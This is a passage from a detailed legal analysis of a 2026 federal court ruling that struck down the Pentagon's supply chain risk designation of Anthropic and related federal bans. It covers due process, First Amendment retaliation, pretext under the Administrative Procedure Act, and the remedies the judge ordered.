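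This duty is separate from the steps in Section 3252. In *National Council of Resistance of Iran v. Department of State* (2001), the D.C. Circuit found that the State Department had followed the statute when it designated a terrorist organization but had still violated due process. Lin cited that case when she rejected the argument that Section 3252's limits on disclosure settled the matter.

In her preliminary ruling in March, the judge had already found a due process violation likely. On 18 August, nine days before her final ruling, the D.C. Circuit gave her a new precedent when it decided a very similar dispute between the Pentagon and Hesai, a Chinese company that makes laser sensors for cars. Garcia (2026) wrote the unanimous panel's opinion in *Hesai Technology Co., Ltd v. United States Department of Defense*.

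Congress requires the secretary of defense to publish a yearly list of "Chinese military companies" operating in the United States. The Pentagon may not buy from companies on the list, and the departments of homeland security and energy may not give them certain contracts or funds. The Pentagon listed Hesai in January 2024, and Hesai sued in May. That October, the Pentagon withdrew the listing and immediately relisted Hesai, citing more reasons and evidence. Hesai saw the new material only after the decision was final.

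The statute did not require notice, but the court held that the Constitution did. The Pentagon should have shown Hesai the unclassified evidence and let it respond before finalizing the decision. The court sent the matter back to the Pentagon but left the listing in place in the meantime.

*Hesai*, a D.C. Circuit decision, did not bind Lin, whose court is in the Ninth Circuit. She found it persuasive and wrote that there was "no principled basis" for treating a Section 3252 designation differently. The government had not offered one. The existing test already accounts for urgency, including any argument the government might have made that a supplier inside military networks can do harm faster than a company on a public list. Anthropic's claim was also easier in one respect, since Anthropic is American and the D.C. Circuit had given these protections to a Chinese company.

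### Reputation and legal status

Anthropic first had to show that the government had taken away something the Constitution protects. It relied on the "stigma-plus" test, which requires a company to show that the government both damaged its reputation and took away a legal right.

The test goes back to *Wisconsin v. Constantineau*, a 1971 Supreme Court case. A police chief had posted notices in a town's liquor stores forbidding the sale of alcohol to a woman named in them. The notices humiliated her and took away a right that other residents had. The court later explained that the loss of that right was critical.

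The stigma to Anthropic was fairly obvious. Lin wrote that the designation officially labeled the company an "adversary" of the United States, and Trump had publicly accused it of putting American lives at risk. More than a hundred business customers had contacted Anthropic about the measures, many worried about being associated with the company. The government argued that Anthropic had suffered no actual stigma, citing reports from April and June that its revenue was growing. Lin gave those reports little weight because she had already blocked the challenged actions in March.

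The "plus" was the loss of the right to compete for government work on the same terms as everyone else. Anthropic had a right to be considered for contracts, though not to win them. The government replied that some agencies had not yet cut ties when the injunction came. Lin said the relevant question was what the orders required, not how quickly agencies complied. When the Pentagon objected in *Hesai* that the company had not named a single contract it wanted, Garcia had similarly reasoned that the disqualification itself was the injury.

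Lin overstated the effect of the Section 3252 designation when she wrote that it made Anthropic "permanently ineligible to be a defense contractor or subcontractor". Earlier in the ruling, she had correctly described it as an exclusion from purchases for national security systems. The mistake does not affect the result, because under the D.C. Circuit's cases, losing access to "some category" of future government contracts is enough.

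A company can also meet the test by showing that the stigma broadly shuts it out of its trade, but that is much harder. The drone maker DJI relied only on this argument for its due process claim in *SZ DJI Technology Co., Ltd. v. United States Department of Defense* (2026), which concerned the same list of Chinese military companies. The D.C. Circuit decided the case four days before *Hesai*. According to Notice & Comment, the court rejected the due process claim but ruled for DJI because the listing was arbitrary and capricious. Lin did not decide whether Anthropic could meet this version of the test, and Anthropic's growing revenue would have made that difficult.

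### Weighing the interests

Once a protected interest is at stake, courts decide how much process the government owes by using a test from *Mathews v. Eldridge*, a 1976 Supreme Court case. They weigh three things:

1. the importance of what the person stands to lose;
2. the risk that the procedure will lead to a mistake, and how much extra safeguards would help;
3. the government's interest in its existing procedure, including the burden of adding more.

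Lin acknowledged that both sides had potentially weighty interests. Anthropic could lose its reputation and its access to federal work, and it estimated that the measures would reduce its 2026 revenue by several billion dollars if they took full effect. The government's interest was national security, which can outweigh almost any commercial loss if the danger is real and immediate.

The risk of a mistake largely decided whether the Pentagon owed Anthropic a hearing. Michael's main fear was that Anthropic would shut off or alter Claude during combat, and Lin found that the company could have "readily dispelled" this misunderstanding. A hearing is most useful when the supplier knows something the agency does not. Here the Pentagon needed to know how Anthropic delivers its models, and Anthropic could have explained that in a few pages.

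With little extra burden, the Pentagon could have sent Anthropic the unclassified parts of Michael's four-page memorandum and waited for a written reply. Secrecy was no obstacle, since the government later made the whole record public.

Anthropic knew from Hegseth's ultimatum that a designation might follow, but the ultimatum concerned only the contract terms. Anthropic could not rebut a claim about remote access that nobody had raised with it. The D.C. Circuit had dealt with a similar problem in *Hesai*, where Hesai knew about its first listing but could not respond to the new evidence behind the second.

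The two social media directives offered Anthropic no procedure for objecting, before or afterward, and agencies began to comply at once. The Office of Personnel Management blocked access to Claude on the day of Trump's post, and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission refused a request to use it the next day. Lin held that the agencies that carried out the directive had also violated due process.

### Was there an emergency?

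The government may act first and hold a hearing later if waiting would defeat the purpose of the action. For example, a suspected terrorist group could move its money if the government warned it before freezing its bank accounts. In 1974, the Supreme Court allowed officials to seize a yacht without notice because the owner could have sailed it away or hidden it. The D.C. Circuit has also allowed the government to close a foreign mission without a prior hearing because international relations can change quickly.

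The government must show why notice would cause a problem in the particular case. In *Hesai*, the Pentagon said a warning might lead companies to hide their ties to foreign governments or move assets into new firms. The court did not see why a publicly traded company already on the list would do so, and a general appeal to national security was not enough.

Lin found no emergency in Anthropic's case either, because the Pentagon decides when to install a new version of Claude. A warning would not have given the company a new way to do harm.

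The case for urgency looks stronger given the situation in early March, when American forces were fighting and Michael feared a shutdown during an operation. If he had been right, even a short delay could have led to deaths. In April the D.C. Circuit refused to suspend the parallel designation, partly because it did not want judges managing the Pentagon's supply of AI "during an active military conflict", according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse.

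But the Pentagon did not act as though it expected immediate sabotage, since it planned to keep using Claude for up to six months. It may have had good reason to, because suddenly removing an important tool during a war is dangerous, but the plan still left time for an exchange of letters. The ordinary procedure in Section 4713 of the US Code gives a supplier 30 days to respond to a very similar accusation. The Pentagon could have followed the same timetable and still had five months of the transition left.

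In the parallel case, a D.C. Circuit panel disagreed, holding in September that Hegseth had stayed within both Section 4713 and the Constitution, even though the same court had decided *Hesai* a month earlier. On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026) reports that Anthropic accuses Hegseth in its petition of skipping the notice and chance to respond that Congress required. The court had not ruled on the petition by 20 November, when Morse predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* (2026) that the court would probably agree to a rehearing.

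### Would a later hearing have been enough?

The government argued that Anthropic had enough opportunity to object afterward because it could ask the Pentagon to reconsider within thirty days, challenge the designation under the Administrative Procedure Act, or sue for breach of contract. Lin replied that the government needed a "strong justification" for postponing the hearing and had not shown one.

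Reconsideration had weaknesses. Anthropic had nothing specific to answer until the Michael memorandum came out in its lawsuit, and it would have been appealing to a department whose head had publicly called the decision final. The process can also be slow. In the Washington case, according to the docket, Anthropic told the court on 4 June, three months after the designation took effect, that it had received the government's decision on reconsideration.

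The lawsuit gives the government a better argument, because Lin granted an injunction less than three weeks after Anthropic sued. But a company cannot count on emergency relief, which the D.C. Circuit refused in April. Defense contractors had also begun to reassess their reliance on Claude before the injunction, and one partner moved its work for the Food and Drug Administration to a competing model.

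At a hearing before the designation, Anthropic could have tried to persuade officials that they were wrong about the technology. In a lawsuit afterward, a judge applying the Administrative Procedure Act decides whether the agency's own record supports the decision, and gives the agency considerable deference. The Pentagon's record contained no explanation from Anthropic of how Claude works on military systems, because the Pentagon had never asked for one. A breach of contract claim would have helped even less. It might have won Anthropic money for a canceled agreement, but it would not have removed the designation or restored the company's right to compete for new work.

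## Why did the judge find that the real motive was to punish speech?

Judge Lin concluded that the government punished Anthropic for criticizing it in public. Officials wrote about the company's rhetoric when they announced the measures, and they kept treating Anthropic as a partner, which made little sense if they feared sabotage. The government said it had acted over a contract term, and some of the same evidence supports that explanation.

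Lin had already called the measures "classic illegal First Amendment retaliation" in March, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Wins Court Order Pausing Trump Ban on AI Tool*. Michael called that decision "a disgrace" and said it contained dozens of factual errors. By August the government disputed few of the facts in Lin's account, and the two sides mainly disagreed about what they showed about motive.

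The First Amendment forbids the government to punish people for protected speech. In the federal courts of the western states, a plaintiff who alleges retaliation must show three things:

1. it engaged in constitutionally protected activity;
2. the government's response would "chill a person of ordinary firmness" from continuing;
3. the protected activity was a "substantial motivating factor" in that response.

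If the plaintiff shows all three, the government can still win by proving that it would have done the same thing without the speech.

### Was there any protected speech?

The government's lawyers argued that "no speech or expressive conduct is at issue". In their view, turning down a contract term is a business decision, even if the company complains about the term in public.

Judge Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California rejected this argument. Anthropic had told the Pentagon, privately and publicly, which uses of Claude it would not permit and why, and some of its reasons were moral. Lin held that this was speech on a matter of public concern, which the First Amendment protects most strongly. She cited *Janus* (2018), a case about public employee unions in which the Supreme Court recognized that contract talks with a government can raise questions of great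 public importance. She also cited *National Rifle Association v. Vullo* (2024), in which the Court held that officials can violate the First Amendment by attacking a speaker's business relationships.

Lin ruled that Anthropic's statements about the contract terms were protected speech, but she did not hold that refusing to sign a contract is also protected. If she had, the government could hardly ever drop a supplier that objected to its terms on principle. Anthropic therefore had to prove that its statements, and not just its refusal, led to the measures.

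### Would the measures deter an ordinary speaker?

The government did not dispute the second part of the test. The standard is objective, so Anthropic could meet it even though it had plainly kept speaking.

Lin also considered how the measures would affect others. Thirty-eight people who work at major AI companies told her that the measures would discourage professional debate about the risks of AI. Trade associations for government contractors wrote that their members feared similar treatment without any "findings or process". These groups supported Anthropic, but the fear they described was reasonable, because any contractor could see what had happened to a company that argued with the Pentagon in public.

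### What the officials wrote

Motive is usually hard to prove because officials rarely write down that they want to punish a critic. In this case, Lin had two public posts and a memorandum in which officials described their complaints about Anthropic. All three refer to both the company's opinions and its contract.

| Document | Words about speech or ideology | Words about the contract |
|---|---|---|
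| Trump's post | "RADICAL LEFT, WOKE COMPANY"; "Leftwing nut jobs" | Anthropic tried to make the Pentagon "obey their Terms of Service" |
| Hegseth's post | "sanctimonious rhetoric"; "corporate virtue-signaling"; "Silicon Valley ideology" | The Pentagon must have access "for every LAWFUL purpose" |
| Michael's memorandum | Anthropic "opted to publicly spat" with the Pentagon | Anthropic insisted on terms stricter than the law |

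Trump and Hegseth both accused Anthropic of trying to "strong-arm" the military. Lin took this to mean public pressure, because she saw nothing in the negotiations that looked like strong-arming. The private talks had been respectful, and Anthropic had offered to help the Pentagon move to another vendor. Her reading is plausible for Hegseth, who used the word in the same sentence as "sanctimonious rhetoric". It is less clear that Trump meant this, because his sentence goes on to complain about Anthropic's terms of service.

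The way the government announced its decision also persuaded Lin. Trump and Hegseth announced the penalties publicly before the Pentagon had begun the formal designation process. She thought this made little sense except as a way to "make a public example" of a critic. An agency that feared a saboteur would normally have more reason to secure its systems before announcing anything.

Michael's memorandum is in one respect stronger evidence than the posts, because a politician's insults may be bluster, but Michael listed Anthropic's public statements among the official reasons for the designation. He also cited the contract terms, but that did not defeat Anthropic's claim at this stage, because speech can be a substantial motive without being the only one.

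James Harlow, the government's lawyer, responded at the July hearing that the First Amendment allows officials to treat speech as evidence of intent, according to Parloff. That is generally right. If a supplier announced that it would corrupt its software, the Pentagon could act on the announcement. But Anthropic's statements showed only that it disagreed with the Pentagon about two uses of Claude.

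### Would the government have acted anyway?

Under *Mt. Healthy v. Doyle*, a 1977 Supreme Court case, the government can win by proving it would have acted anyway. The case involved a teacher who lost his job after he told a radio station about a school memo. He had also made obscene gestures at students, and the court did not want the disclosure to protect him from a dismissal he would have faced regardless. The government must prove that it *would* have made the same decision, not just that it lawfully *could* have.

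The government had a serious argument that it was not punishing speech. Anthropic had campaigned for AI safety since its founding, and the Pentagon had kept giving it work. Negotiations continued after Amodei's essay and newspaper interview. In his ultimatum, Hegseth demanded the "all lawful uses" clause and did not demand that Anthropic stay silent. The penalties came when Anthropic refused. The government's lawyers therefore argued that if the company had refused without speaking publicly, the Pentagon "still would have assessed the same risk".

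Lin gave two main reasons for rejecting this. First, the government's own lawyers wrote in their brief that the Pentagon feared a secretly altered model "regardless of DoW's contractual rights". She took this as a concession that Anthropic could not have avoided the measures by accepting the clause.

The judge's conclusion that the contract was not the cause is one of the weaker steps in her reasoning. A risk can exist under any contract and still seem more serious to officials after a supplier refuses a particular term. The government had also told her in March that it would not have acted if Anthropic had accepted the clause. Even if she was right about the contract, it would not follow that speech was the cause.

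Her other reason is more convincing. The Pentagon had cleared Anthropic for classified work with both restrictions in force, and it raised a supply chain risk only after newspapers reported the dispute. The penalties came the day after Amodei's public refusal. Since the restrictions were not new, this timing suggests that the publicity prompted the penalties.

The government could point out that Pentagon policy had changed, as well as the publicity. In January, Hegseth ordered that every Pentagon AI contract include an "any lawful use" clause, so a restriction that was acceptable in 2025 broke department policy in 2026. This explains why the Pentagon pressed Anthropic so hard, but not why officials answered a refusal with a label meant for saboteurs when they could have bought from someone else.

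Two of the three judges in the parallel Washington case later concluded from much the same timeline that Anthropic's refusal, not its advocacy, caused the designation, according to Reason's *Anthropic’s “Supply Chain Risk” Designation Stemmed from Its Refusing to Agree* (2026).

### Private bargaining and public punishment

The government also argued that if the dispute had been about speech, the Pentagon would not have kept negotiating after Anthropic's public statements. Lin thought the continued talks supported the conclusion that it was about speech.

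Judge Lin noted that Michael and Amodei privately traded drafts until 4 March and seemed optimistic about a deal. Meanwhile, as the press covered Anthropic's criticism, Hegseth threatened the company with a designation, and he and Trump then announced the penalties. Lin inferred that officials could tolerate Anthropic's bargaining position, since they were still negotiating over it, and that they wanted to punish its public stance. She accepted that the government might have "quietly made a deal" after punishing the company, and thought this made the retaliation clearer.

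The judge did not discuss another possible explanation, that Hegseth used the designation as leverage. He may have threatened it to get the clause he wanted, then carried out the threat to show he was serious, while Michael remained open to a deal. In that case, the fear of sabotage would still not have been genuine, but the purpose would have been to win a contract dispute rather than to silence a critic.

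The posts only partly fit this explanation. Hegseth called his decision "final" and the relationship "permanently altered", and Trump wrote that the government would never do business with Anthropic again. Those statements would be odd if the government still hoped Anthropic would sign, and the insults about ideology did nothing to make a deal more likely. But the leverage explanation accounts well for the ultimatum, and a judge who drew every reasonable inference in the government's favor, as the rules for summary judgment require, might have found the explanation reasonable enough to need a trial.

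### The Defense Production Act, the email and Mythos

Lin pointed to conduct before, just after and long after the designation that she found inconsistent with a real fear of sabotage.

At the 24 February meeting, Hegseth had threatened Anthropic with either a designation or the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that lets the president direct private companies to supply goods for national defense. Using the act would have meant that Anthropic was essential to national security, while the designation meant that it was a danger. Both could be true, since a country can depend on a company it does not trust. But the government later said it feared that Anthropic would hide something harmful in its next model, and forcing an unwilling company to deliver more models would be a strange response to that fear.

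The second piece of evidence was Michael's email on the morning of 4 March. Two days earlier he had called Anthropic a "hostile party" and an "unacceptable national security threat". In the email, he thanked Amodei for sending a draft so quickly, said they were "very close", and hoped the new language would work because he was "running out of time". Hegseth had signed the determination on 3 March, but Anthropic did not receive the letter until the evening of 4 March. Michael may have believed a deal could still stop the designation from going out.

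If so, the email badly damages the government's account, because new contract language could settle an argument about permitted uses but would not remove a risk of sabotage. Michael might have answered that a signed agreement would have restored his trust in Anthropic's leaders. A negotiator could reasonably feel that way, but it is hard to reconcile with a finding, which had already been signed, that only exclusion would protect national security.

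The last piece of evidence concerned Mythos, a newer Anthropic model. On 7 April the company announced Project Glasswing, an initiative to use Mythos for defensive cybersecurity. It briefed senior officials at several agencies before releasing the model outside the company, and later gave government partners access. On 17 April, Amodei and senior White House officials discussed "opportunities for collaboration". According to news reports from around that time, the White House budget office was preparing rules for agencies to use Mythos, and NASA and the National Security Agency, which is part of the Pentagon, had begun to deploy it.

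Before the July hearing, Lin asked the government whether any agency had expanded its use of Claude. Harlow objected that the answer was confidential and concerned events after the designation. Lin replied that people's later actions can give insight into their intent. According to Parloff, Harlow said he was not authorized to answer and offered to work out a written response later. In her ruling, Lin noted that the government had submitted no evidence explaining why it would work on such projects with a company it considered an intolerable risk.

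Mythos is the weakest of the three pieces of evidence. Lin's injunction had suspended the measures by the time of these talks, so agencies were free to deal with Anthropic. Most of the officials involved had not made the designation. An agency responsible for defending networks might also want to see a powerful new hacking tool regardless of who made it. Harlow told Lin that the Pentagon as a whole was still phasing out Anthropic's products, as a department that distrusted the company would.

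### Could officials want Claude and still distrust Anthropic?

Officials could distrust Anthropic and still want its product, as many buyers do with a supplier they cannot easily replace. Depending on a product gives officials more reason to worry about who controls it. Hegseth could sincerely have admired Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and resented the company that set limits on it. Lin's evidence that officials still wanted the product therefore does not prove that the distrust was invented.

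But the government could not rely on ordinary distrust. It had to defend a finding that Anthropic might secretly sabotage military systems. Officials who feared sabotage would be expected to stop accepting new models, or at least to test them with unusual care, and to warn other agencies in specific terms. Lin instead saw that the Pentagon had offered to compel more deliveries and tried to sign a new contract. Her inference is persuasive about sabotage, but much less so about general distrust.

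The evidence shows that the official reason, the risk of sabotage, was probably not the real one, but it doesn't show that the real motive was to punish speech. To reach that finding, Lin needed the wording of the posts and the memorandum, together with the timing.

Lin's finding on motive is open to challenge because she made it without a trial. In the Ninth Circuit's *American Federation of Government Employees v. Trump* (2026), Judge John Owens quoted an earlier decision calling the *Mt. Healthy* inquiry "purely a question of fact". Such questions normally go to trial if reasonable people could answer them differently. But both sides had told Lin she could decide the case on the written record. The government also had the burden of proof on the *Mt. Healthy* question, and Michael's declarations did little to meet it.

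The government's case was especially weak on Trump's directive. At the hearing, Lin said she saw nothing in the record from 27 February about whether Anthropic posed a threat, and asked how she could know that Trump had seen the Pentagon's documents. Harlow told her to judge the directive on the face of the Truth Social post, which referred to "Leftwing nut jobs". The government therefore had to prove a lawful motive from the text of that post.

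### The Pickering balance

The government argued that Lin should have used a test more forgiving to the government. In *Pickering v. Board of Education* (1968), a school board had fired a teacher for criticizing the board's spending in a letter to a newspaper. The Supreme Court ruled for the teacher, but recognized that a public employer needs some control over what its staff say. Courts therefore weigh the employee's interest in speaking on public matters against the government's interest in running an effective service. In *Board of County Commissioners v. Umbehr* (1996), the Supreme Court extended this test to independent contractors, in a case brought by a trash hauler who had criticized the county that hired him.

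Lin held that the balance did not apply. Courts use it when the government acts as an employer or customer, for instance by ending a contract or declining to award one. In her view, the government had used its sovereign power, the power to govern the public at large. It had barred Anthropic from work with every federal agency and told private companies to stop doing business with Anthropic. She added that the government had made an example of Anthropic to influence other AI companies and contractors, and that deterring outsiders has little to do with managing one's own workforce.

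Some of Harlow's answers at the hearing supported Lin's conclusion. According to Parloff, Lin posed a hypothetical in which the government cancels a drone maker's contract and a billboard warns others not to do business with the company. Harlow agreed that this would be "veering more toward" sovereign or regulatory power. He also said he did not see how *Pickering* could cover a boycott unrelated to the Pentagon's national security systems. But he insisted that a message directed only at other contractors would stay within *Pickering*, and he objected to the word "sovereign," saying that everything a government does is sovereign in some sense.

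Lin assessed the three actions together and wrote that the government had conceded she must. That concession is less clear in Parloff's live notes, where Harlow complains about a tendency to "lump all the defendants together" and says that each official acts under separate powers. The point could be important on appeal, because a court that separated the three actions could apply *Pickering* to the Section 3252 designation. The boycott and the government-wide ban clearly went beyond contracting, but the designation only excluded Anthropic from certain military purchases, so on its own it looks much more like a customer's decision.

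Lin also explained why Anthropic would win under *Pickering*, which required the company to have spoken on a matter of public concern. The government called Anthropic's statements the "public airing" of objections to a contract. Lin answered that Anthropic was discussing the limits of government use of advanced AI, a subject that concerns far more people than the two parties to a contract.

The government then had to show that its legitimate interests outweighed Anthropic's right to speak. It cited national security, arguing that the Pentagon had lost trust in the company and saw a substantial risk of interference with military operations. Lin found that the measures went far beyond that risk. A ban covering agencies with no national security role could not protect a weapon system, and neither could a boycott covering business unrelated to the military.

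That reasoning works well against the two posts but not against the designation, which covered only national security systems. For the designation, Lin relied on the errors in Michael's technical claims and on official conduct that contradicted a fear of sabotage. She accepted that judges owe the government deference on security but cited a 2010 decision in which the Supreme Court said that such concerns "do not warrant abdication of the judicial role". Thayer thought she had undervalued the military's need for certainty but agreed that the government cannot end judicial review just by invoking "national security".

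Lin was also troubled by how far the government's argument might reach. She asked Harlow whether officials would violate the First Amendment if they ended a contract solely to stop criticism of the president. According to Parloff's notes, Harlow acknowledged that the Supreme Court had never accepted mere dislike of criticism as a legitimate interest, but he would not rule out such an argument in a future case. She then imagined the government canceling the defense contracts of everyone who had ever criticized the president, on the ground that critics cannot be trusted. Harlow said the answer would depend on the facts the government could present. Under his approach, the government could treat criticism as a security problem by saying that it had caused a loss of trust, and speech would be protected only by the need to justify that loss with facts.

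### The union case

*American Federation of Government Employees v. Trump* was the most difficult precedent for Anthropic, because the government had won it in the appeals court above Lin's. In March 2025, Trump signed an executive order that exempted many agencies from collective bargaining law, citing national security. Six unions representing about 800,000 federal workers sued, alleging that he was retaliating against them for their lawsuits and public criticism. In a fact sheet published with the order, the White House complained that some unions had "declared war on President Trump's agenda". A trial judge relied heavily on the fact sheet in blocking the order.

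The Ninth Circuit lifted that injunction in February 2026 and amended its opinion in June. The court assumed that the unions had made an initial case of retaliation but held that Trump would have issued the order anyway. The order contained no hostile language. The fact sheet did, but most of it explained how bargaining rules could slow down agencies with security duties, and the judges saw no need to read it "in the worst possible light". They also declined to infer a bad motive from the choice of agencies, although the unions argued that some had no meaningful security role.

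Lin wrote that Anthropic's case bore "no resemblance" to the union case. In that case, the hostile remarks were in a separate document, while Trump and Hegseth had put theirs in the directives themselves. The order the unions faced also had a legitimate basis in national security, and she had found none for the measures against Anthropic.

The contrast is clear for the two posts but less clear for the formal determination of 3 March, which reads as an ordinary legal document, like the executive order. The government could argue that the posts are only the equivalent of the fact sheet in the union case. Anthropic's best reply is that Michael's memorandum, the basis for the determination, itself cites the company's public statements as a reason for distrust. The union ruling was also preliminary, and Owens wrote separately to warn that a full record, which Lin had, might lead to a different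 result.

### The separate finding of pretext

Lin also held that the designation was arbitrary and capricious under the Administrative Procedure Act, because the Pentagon gave implausible reasons that contradicted the evidence and had apparently not considered milder measures. She added that the reasons "appear pretextual", meaning that they did not seem to be the real ones.

The judge relied on *Department of Commerce v. New York* (2019). The secretary of commerce had decided to ask about citizenship on the 2020 census and said that the Justice Department needed the data to enforce the Voting Rights Act. The evidence showed that he had wanted the question long before, and that his staff had looked for an agency to request it. The Supreme Court held that the explanation was contrived. Officials may have unstated political reasons for a decision, but agencies must "offer genuine justifications"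 that courts and the public can examine.

The government again relied on *Biden v. Texas*, the immigration case about an outcome that the agency had favored in advance. The justices in that case described the census case as having an "accumulation of unusual circumstances", so Lin needed more than proof that Hegseth had made up his mind early. She found such an accumulation here too, because Hegseth had announced the result before his staff wrote down the reasons, the Pentagon had skipped required steps, and its account of the technical danger had changed during the lawsuit.

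The last of these deserves less weight than the others, because lawyers often drop weak arguments as a case goes on. The order of events is much more telling, because Hegseth announced his decision before anyone at the Pentagon had produced a risk analysis. In the census case, the secretary at least had another agency's request when he announced his.

Pretext is easier to establish than retaliation because a court only has to find that the stated reason was not genuine, without identifying the real one. If Hegseth used the designation purely as leverage in the contract talks, Anthropic's First Amendment claim could well fail, but the designation would still rest on a false explanation. An appeals court could therefore disagree with Lin about speech and still uphold her ruling that the designation was arbitrary.

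### Why she looked outside the record

Michael's "very close" email was not in the administrative record, although the government had included many of his other emails with Amodei. This did not matter for the First Amendment claim, because Lin could look beyond the record on constitutional questions. Otherwise, an agency could easily hide a bad motive by choosing which documents the judge saw.

To consider the email on the APA claim, Lin needed the bad-faith exception, and she cited a 2020 decision calling pretext "the paradigm of agency bad faith". Using the email to prove the bad faith needed to admit it would have been circular. Lin avoided this by first finding significant evidence of pretext in the record alone, and then admitting the email as further support.

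Lin did not mention Mythos in this part of her analysis. Harlow had objected that the Mythos talks took place after the designation and were not in the record. His objection is much stronger under the APA, where the question is how the Pentagon justified its decision in March. Lin also admitted Ramasamy's declaration about how Claude runs on military systems as evidence of pretext. The declaration made Michael's warnings about a shutdown in battle look unfounded, but by itself it cannot show whether he knew that when he wrote them, and an honest mistake about the technology would not be a pretext.

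## What did the ruling order, and what changed in practice?

Judge Lin canceled the designation and the contractor boycott, and permanently barred the government from enforcing the two directives. She did not require anyone to buy Claude. The Pentagon kept moving to other suppliers, and by early October it had reportedly stopped using Anthropic's products altogether.

### The five claims

The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California decided Anthropic's five claims as follows:

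| Claim | Result |
|---|---|
| The Hegseth Directive and the designation violated the APA | Anthropic won against Hegseth and the Pentagon |
| The challenged actions were retaliation for speech (First Amendment) | Anthropic won against every agency that took part |
| The Presidential Directive exceeded the president's constitutional power | The government won |
| Anthropic received no notice or chance to respond (Fifth Amendment) | Anthropic won against every agency that took part |
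| Agencies unlawfully cut off Anthropic (Section 558 of the APA) | Anthropic won against the Pentagon and eight other agencies; the government won for five |

The National Endowment for the Arts, the Social Security Administration, the Federal Reserve Board and the Executive Office of the President won on every claim against them because Anthropic conceded that it had no evidence that they had carried out the measures. In March, Lin had used the Endowment to illustrate how far the ban reached, but the ban seems to have had no practical effect there.

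Lin did not rule on some of Anthropic's arguments, including one that the government had discriminated against the company's viewpoint. Anthropic could try to raise that argument again if an appeals court rejects her finding of retaliation.

### Why the claim about presidential power failed

Anthropic argued that neither a statute nor the Constitution allowed the president to order every agency to stop using one company's technology. Lawyers call an order that exceeds an official's powers *ultra vires*. The leading case is *Youngstown Sheet & Tube Co. v. Sawyer* (1952), in which the Supreme Court stopped President Truman's takeover of the country's steel mills and held that a president's order must rest on an act of Congress or the Constitution.

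Anthropic based its constitutional claim partly on four procurement laws, which it cited as examples of how Congress regulates exclusion from federal contracts, but it did not sue for a violation of any of them. Under *Dalton v. Specter* (1994), a president who exceeds his authority under a statute does not automatically violate the Constitution. Anthropic therefore had to show that the president had no constitutional authority of his own to issue the order. Lin found that Anthropic's "passing references" to the statutes and to Congress's control of spending did not show this.

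Lin found that Anthropic had failed to prove that a president may not ban a company from all federal work, but she did not hold that such a ban is lawful. Losing this argument made little difference to Anthropic, because Lin blocked the directive on First Amendment and due process grounds. It could matter more to a company that faces a similar ban with no evidence of retaliation, since that company would have to make the argument about presidential power much more fully.

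### Which agencies broke Section 558?

Section 558 bars agencies from imposing sanctions or issuing orders without legal authority. Anthropic used it to challenge the agencies that had cut ties after President Trump's post. The government said these agencies were "merely engaged in internal IT housekeeping", but the agencies had said they were carrying out the president's order, which Lin had already found unconstitutional. The government's answer would be a good one for an agency that had compared several AI models and preferred another.

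Anthropic also had to show that each agency's action was final, as it had done for the contractor boycott. Lin thought the legal consequences were clear where an agency had stopped using Claude, because Anthropic lost a client and could not seek new business there. The record showed a finished decision for some agencies but not for others.

| Agency | What the record shows | Final action? |
|---|---|---|
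| Treasury | Announced the end of all use; removed the models within a week | Yes |
| Federal Housing Finance Agency | Director announced the end of all use | Yes |
| State | Staff received instructions to cancel everything and drop Anthropic as a subcontractor | Yes |
| General Services Administration | Suspended all Anthropic models on a shared government platform | Yes |
| Office of Personnel Management | Blocked access to Claude | Yes |
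| Nuclear Regulatory Commission | Refused a request to use Claude and prohibited its use | Yes |
| Homeland Security | Leaders ordered firewall blocks for all users | Yes |
| Energy | Its nuclear security branch issued stop-work orders | Yes |
| Health and Human Services | Announced that it would disable Claude; told staff to look for alternatives | Not shown |
| Commerce | Several offices removed Anthropic's products | Not shown |
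| Veterans Affairs | Suspended access until further guidance | Not shown |
| Securities and Exchange Commission | Gave instructions to take Claude off a website so that nobody could use it | Not shown |
| NASA | Ended at least some access | Not shown |

Veterans Affairs is the easiest of the five to understand, because it was waiting for guidance and had not yet decided. The Securities and Exchange Commission is harder, because its instruction looks about as firm as Homeland Security's firewall blocks. Lin cited the record for each of the five agencies but did not explain each difference. The differences had little effect on the outcome, because she found that all five agencies had violated the First Amendment and due process.

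### What the relief order did

Lin set out the remedies in a separate order on the same day. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse, she:

- declared that the challenged actions violated the First Amendment, the Due Process Clause and the APA;
- vacated the Section 3252 designation, which means she canceled it, and sent the matter back to the Pentagon;
- vacated the contractor boycott and the steps that other agencies had taken to carry out the Presidential Directive;
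- barred the government from implementing, enforcing or giving effect to the directives.

Lin did not vacate the Presidential Directive itself, because vacatur under the APA applies to agency actions and the president is not an agency. The government also argued that she could not issue a declaration against the president. She replied that he was not a party to the case and that her order was aimed at the agencies carrying out his instructions.

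The injunction's one small gap is that it does not cover what the Federal Housing Finance Agency does as conservator of the mortgage companies Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac. The government argued that a court could not restrain the agency in that role, and Anthropic never responded to this argument, so Lin limited the injunction to the agency's own conduct.

### Why she canceled the designation

The government asked Lin to send the designation and the Hegseth Directive back to the Pentagon without canceling them, as the D.C. Circuit had done with the listing in *Hesai* nine days earlier.

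When deciding whether to cancel a flawed agency decision, courts in the western states consider how serious the agency's errors were and how much disruption canceling it would cause. In a 2012 case about a power plant, the Ninth Circuit left a flawed decision in place because canceling it could have caused blackouts. Lin saw no comparable danger in this case. Her preliminary injunction had blocked the measures for more than five months, and the government had not identified any harm from it.

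The errors were also more serious than those in *Hesai*, where the D.C. Circuit had found only procedural ones. The Pentagon could hold the missing hearing and might then lawfully reach the same result, but a hearing would not make Anthropic meet the statutory definition or give Hegseth a power over contractors that he had never had.

### Why she added an injunction and refused a delay

The government also argued that if Lin canceled the measures, she could not also forbid them. It had some support in *Monsanto v. Geertson Seed Farms* (2010), where the Supreme Court wrote that a court should not add an injunction if canceling the challenged action is enough. Lin answered that canceling the measures was not enough because it would not affect the Presidential Directive, prevent agencies from carrying out that directive again, or protect Anthropic from further retaliation.

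To get a permanent injunction, Anthropic again had to show irreparable harm. Lin relied mainly on the constitutional violations, which courts treat as irreparable harm in themselves. The government said it had voluntarily stopped the conduct at issue. Lin did not consider this a reliable promise, because the government was still defending the measures and would not agree to an order blocking them.

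The government also asked for a seven-day delay like the one Lin had granted in March, and she refused. The government had been complying with the earlier order since the spring, so another week of compliance would not obviously hurt it.

### The harm to Anthropic's business

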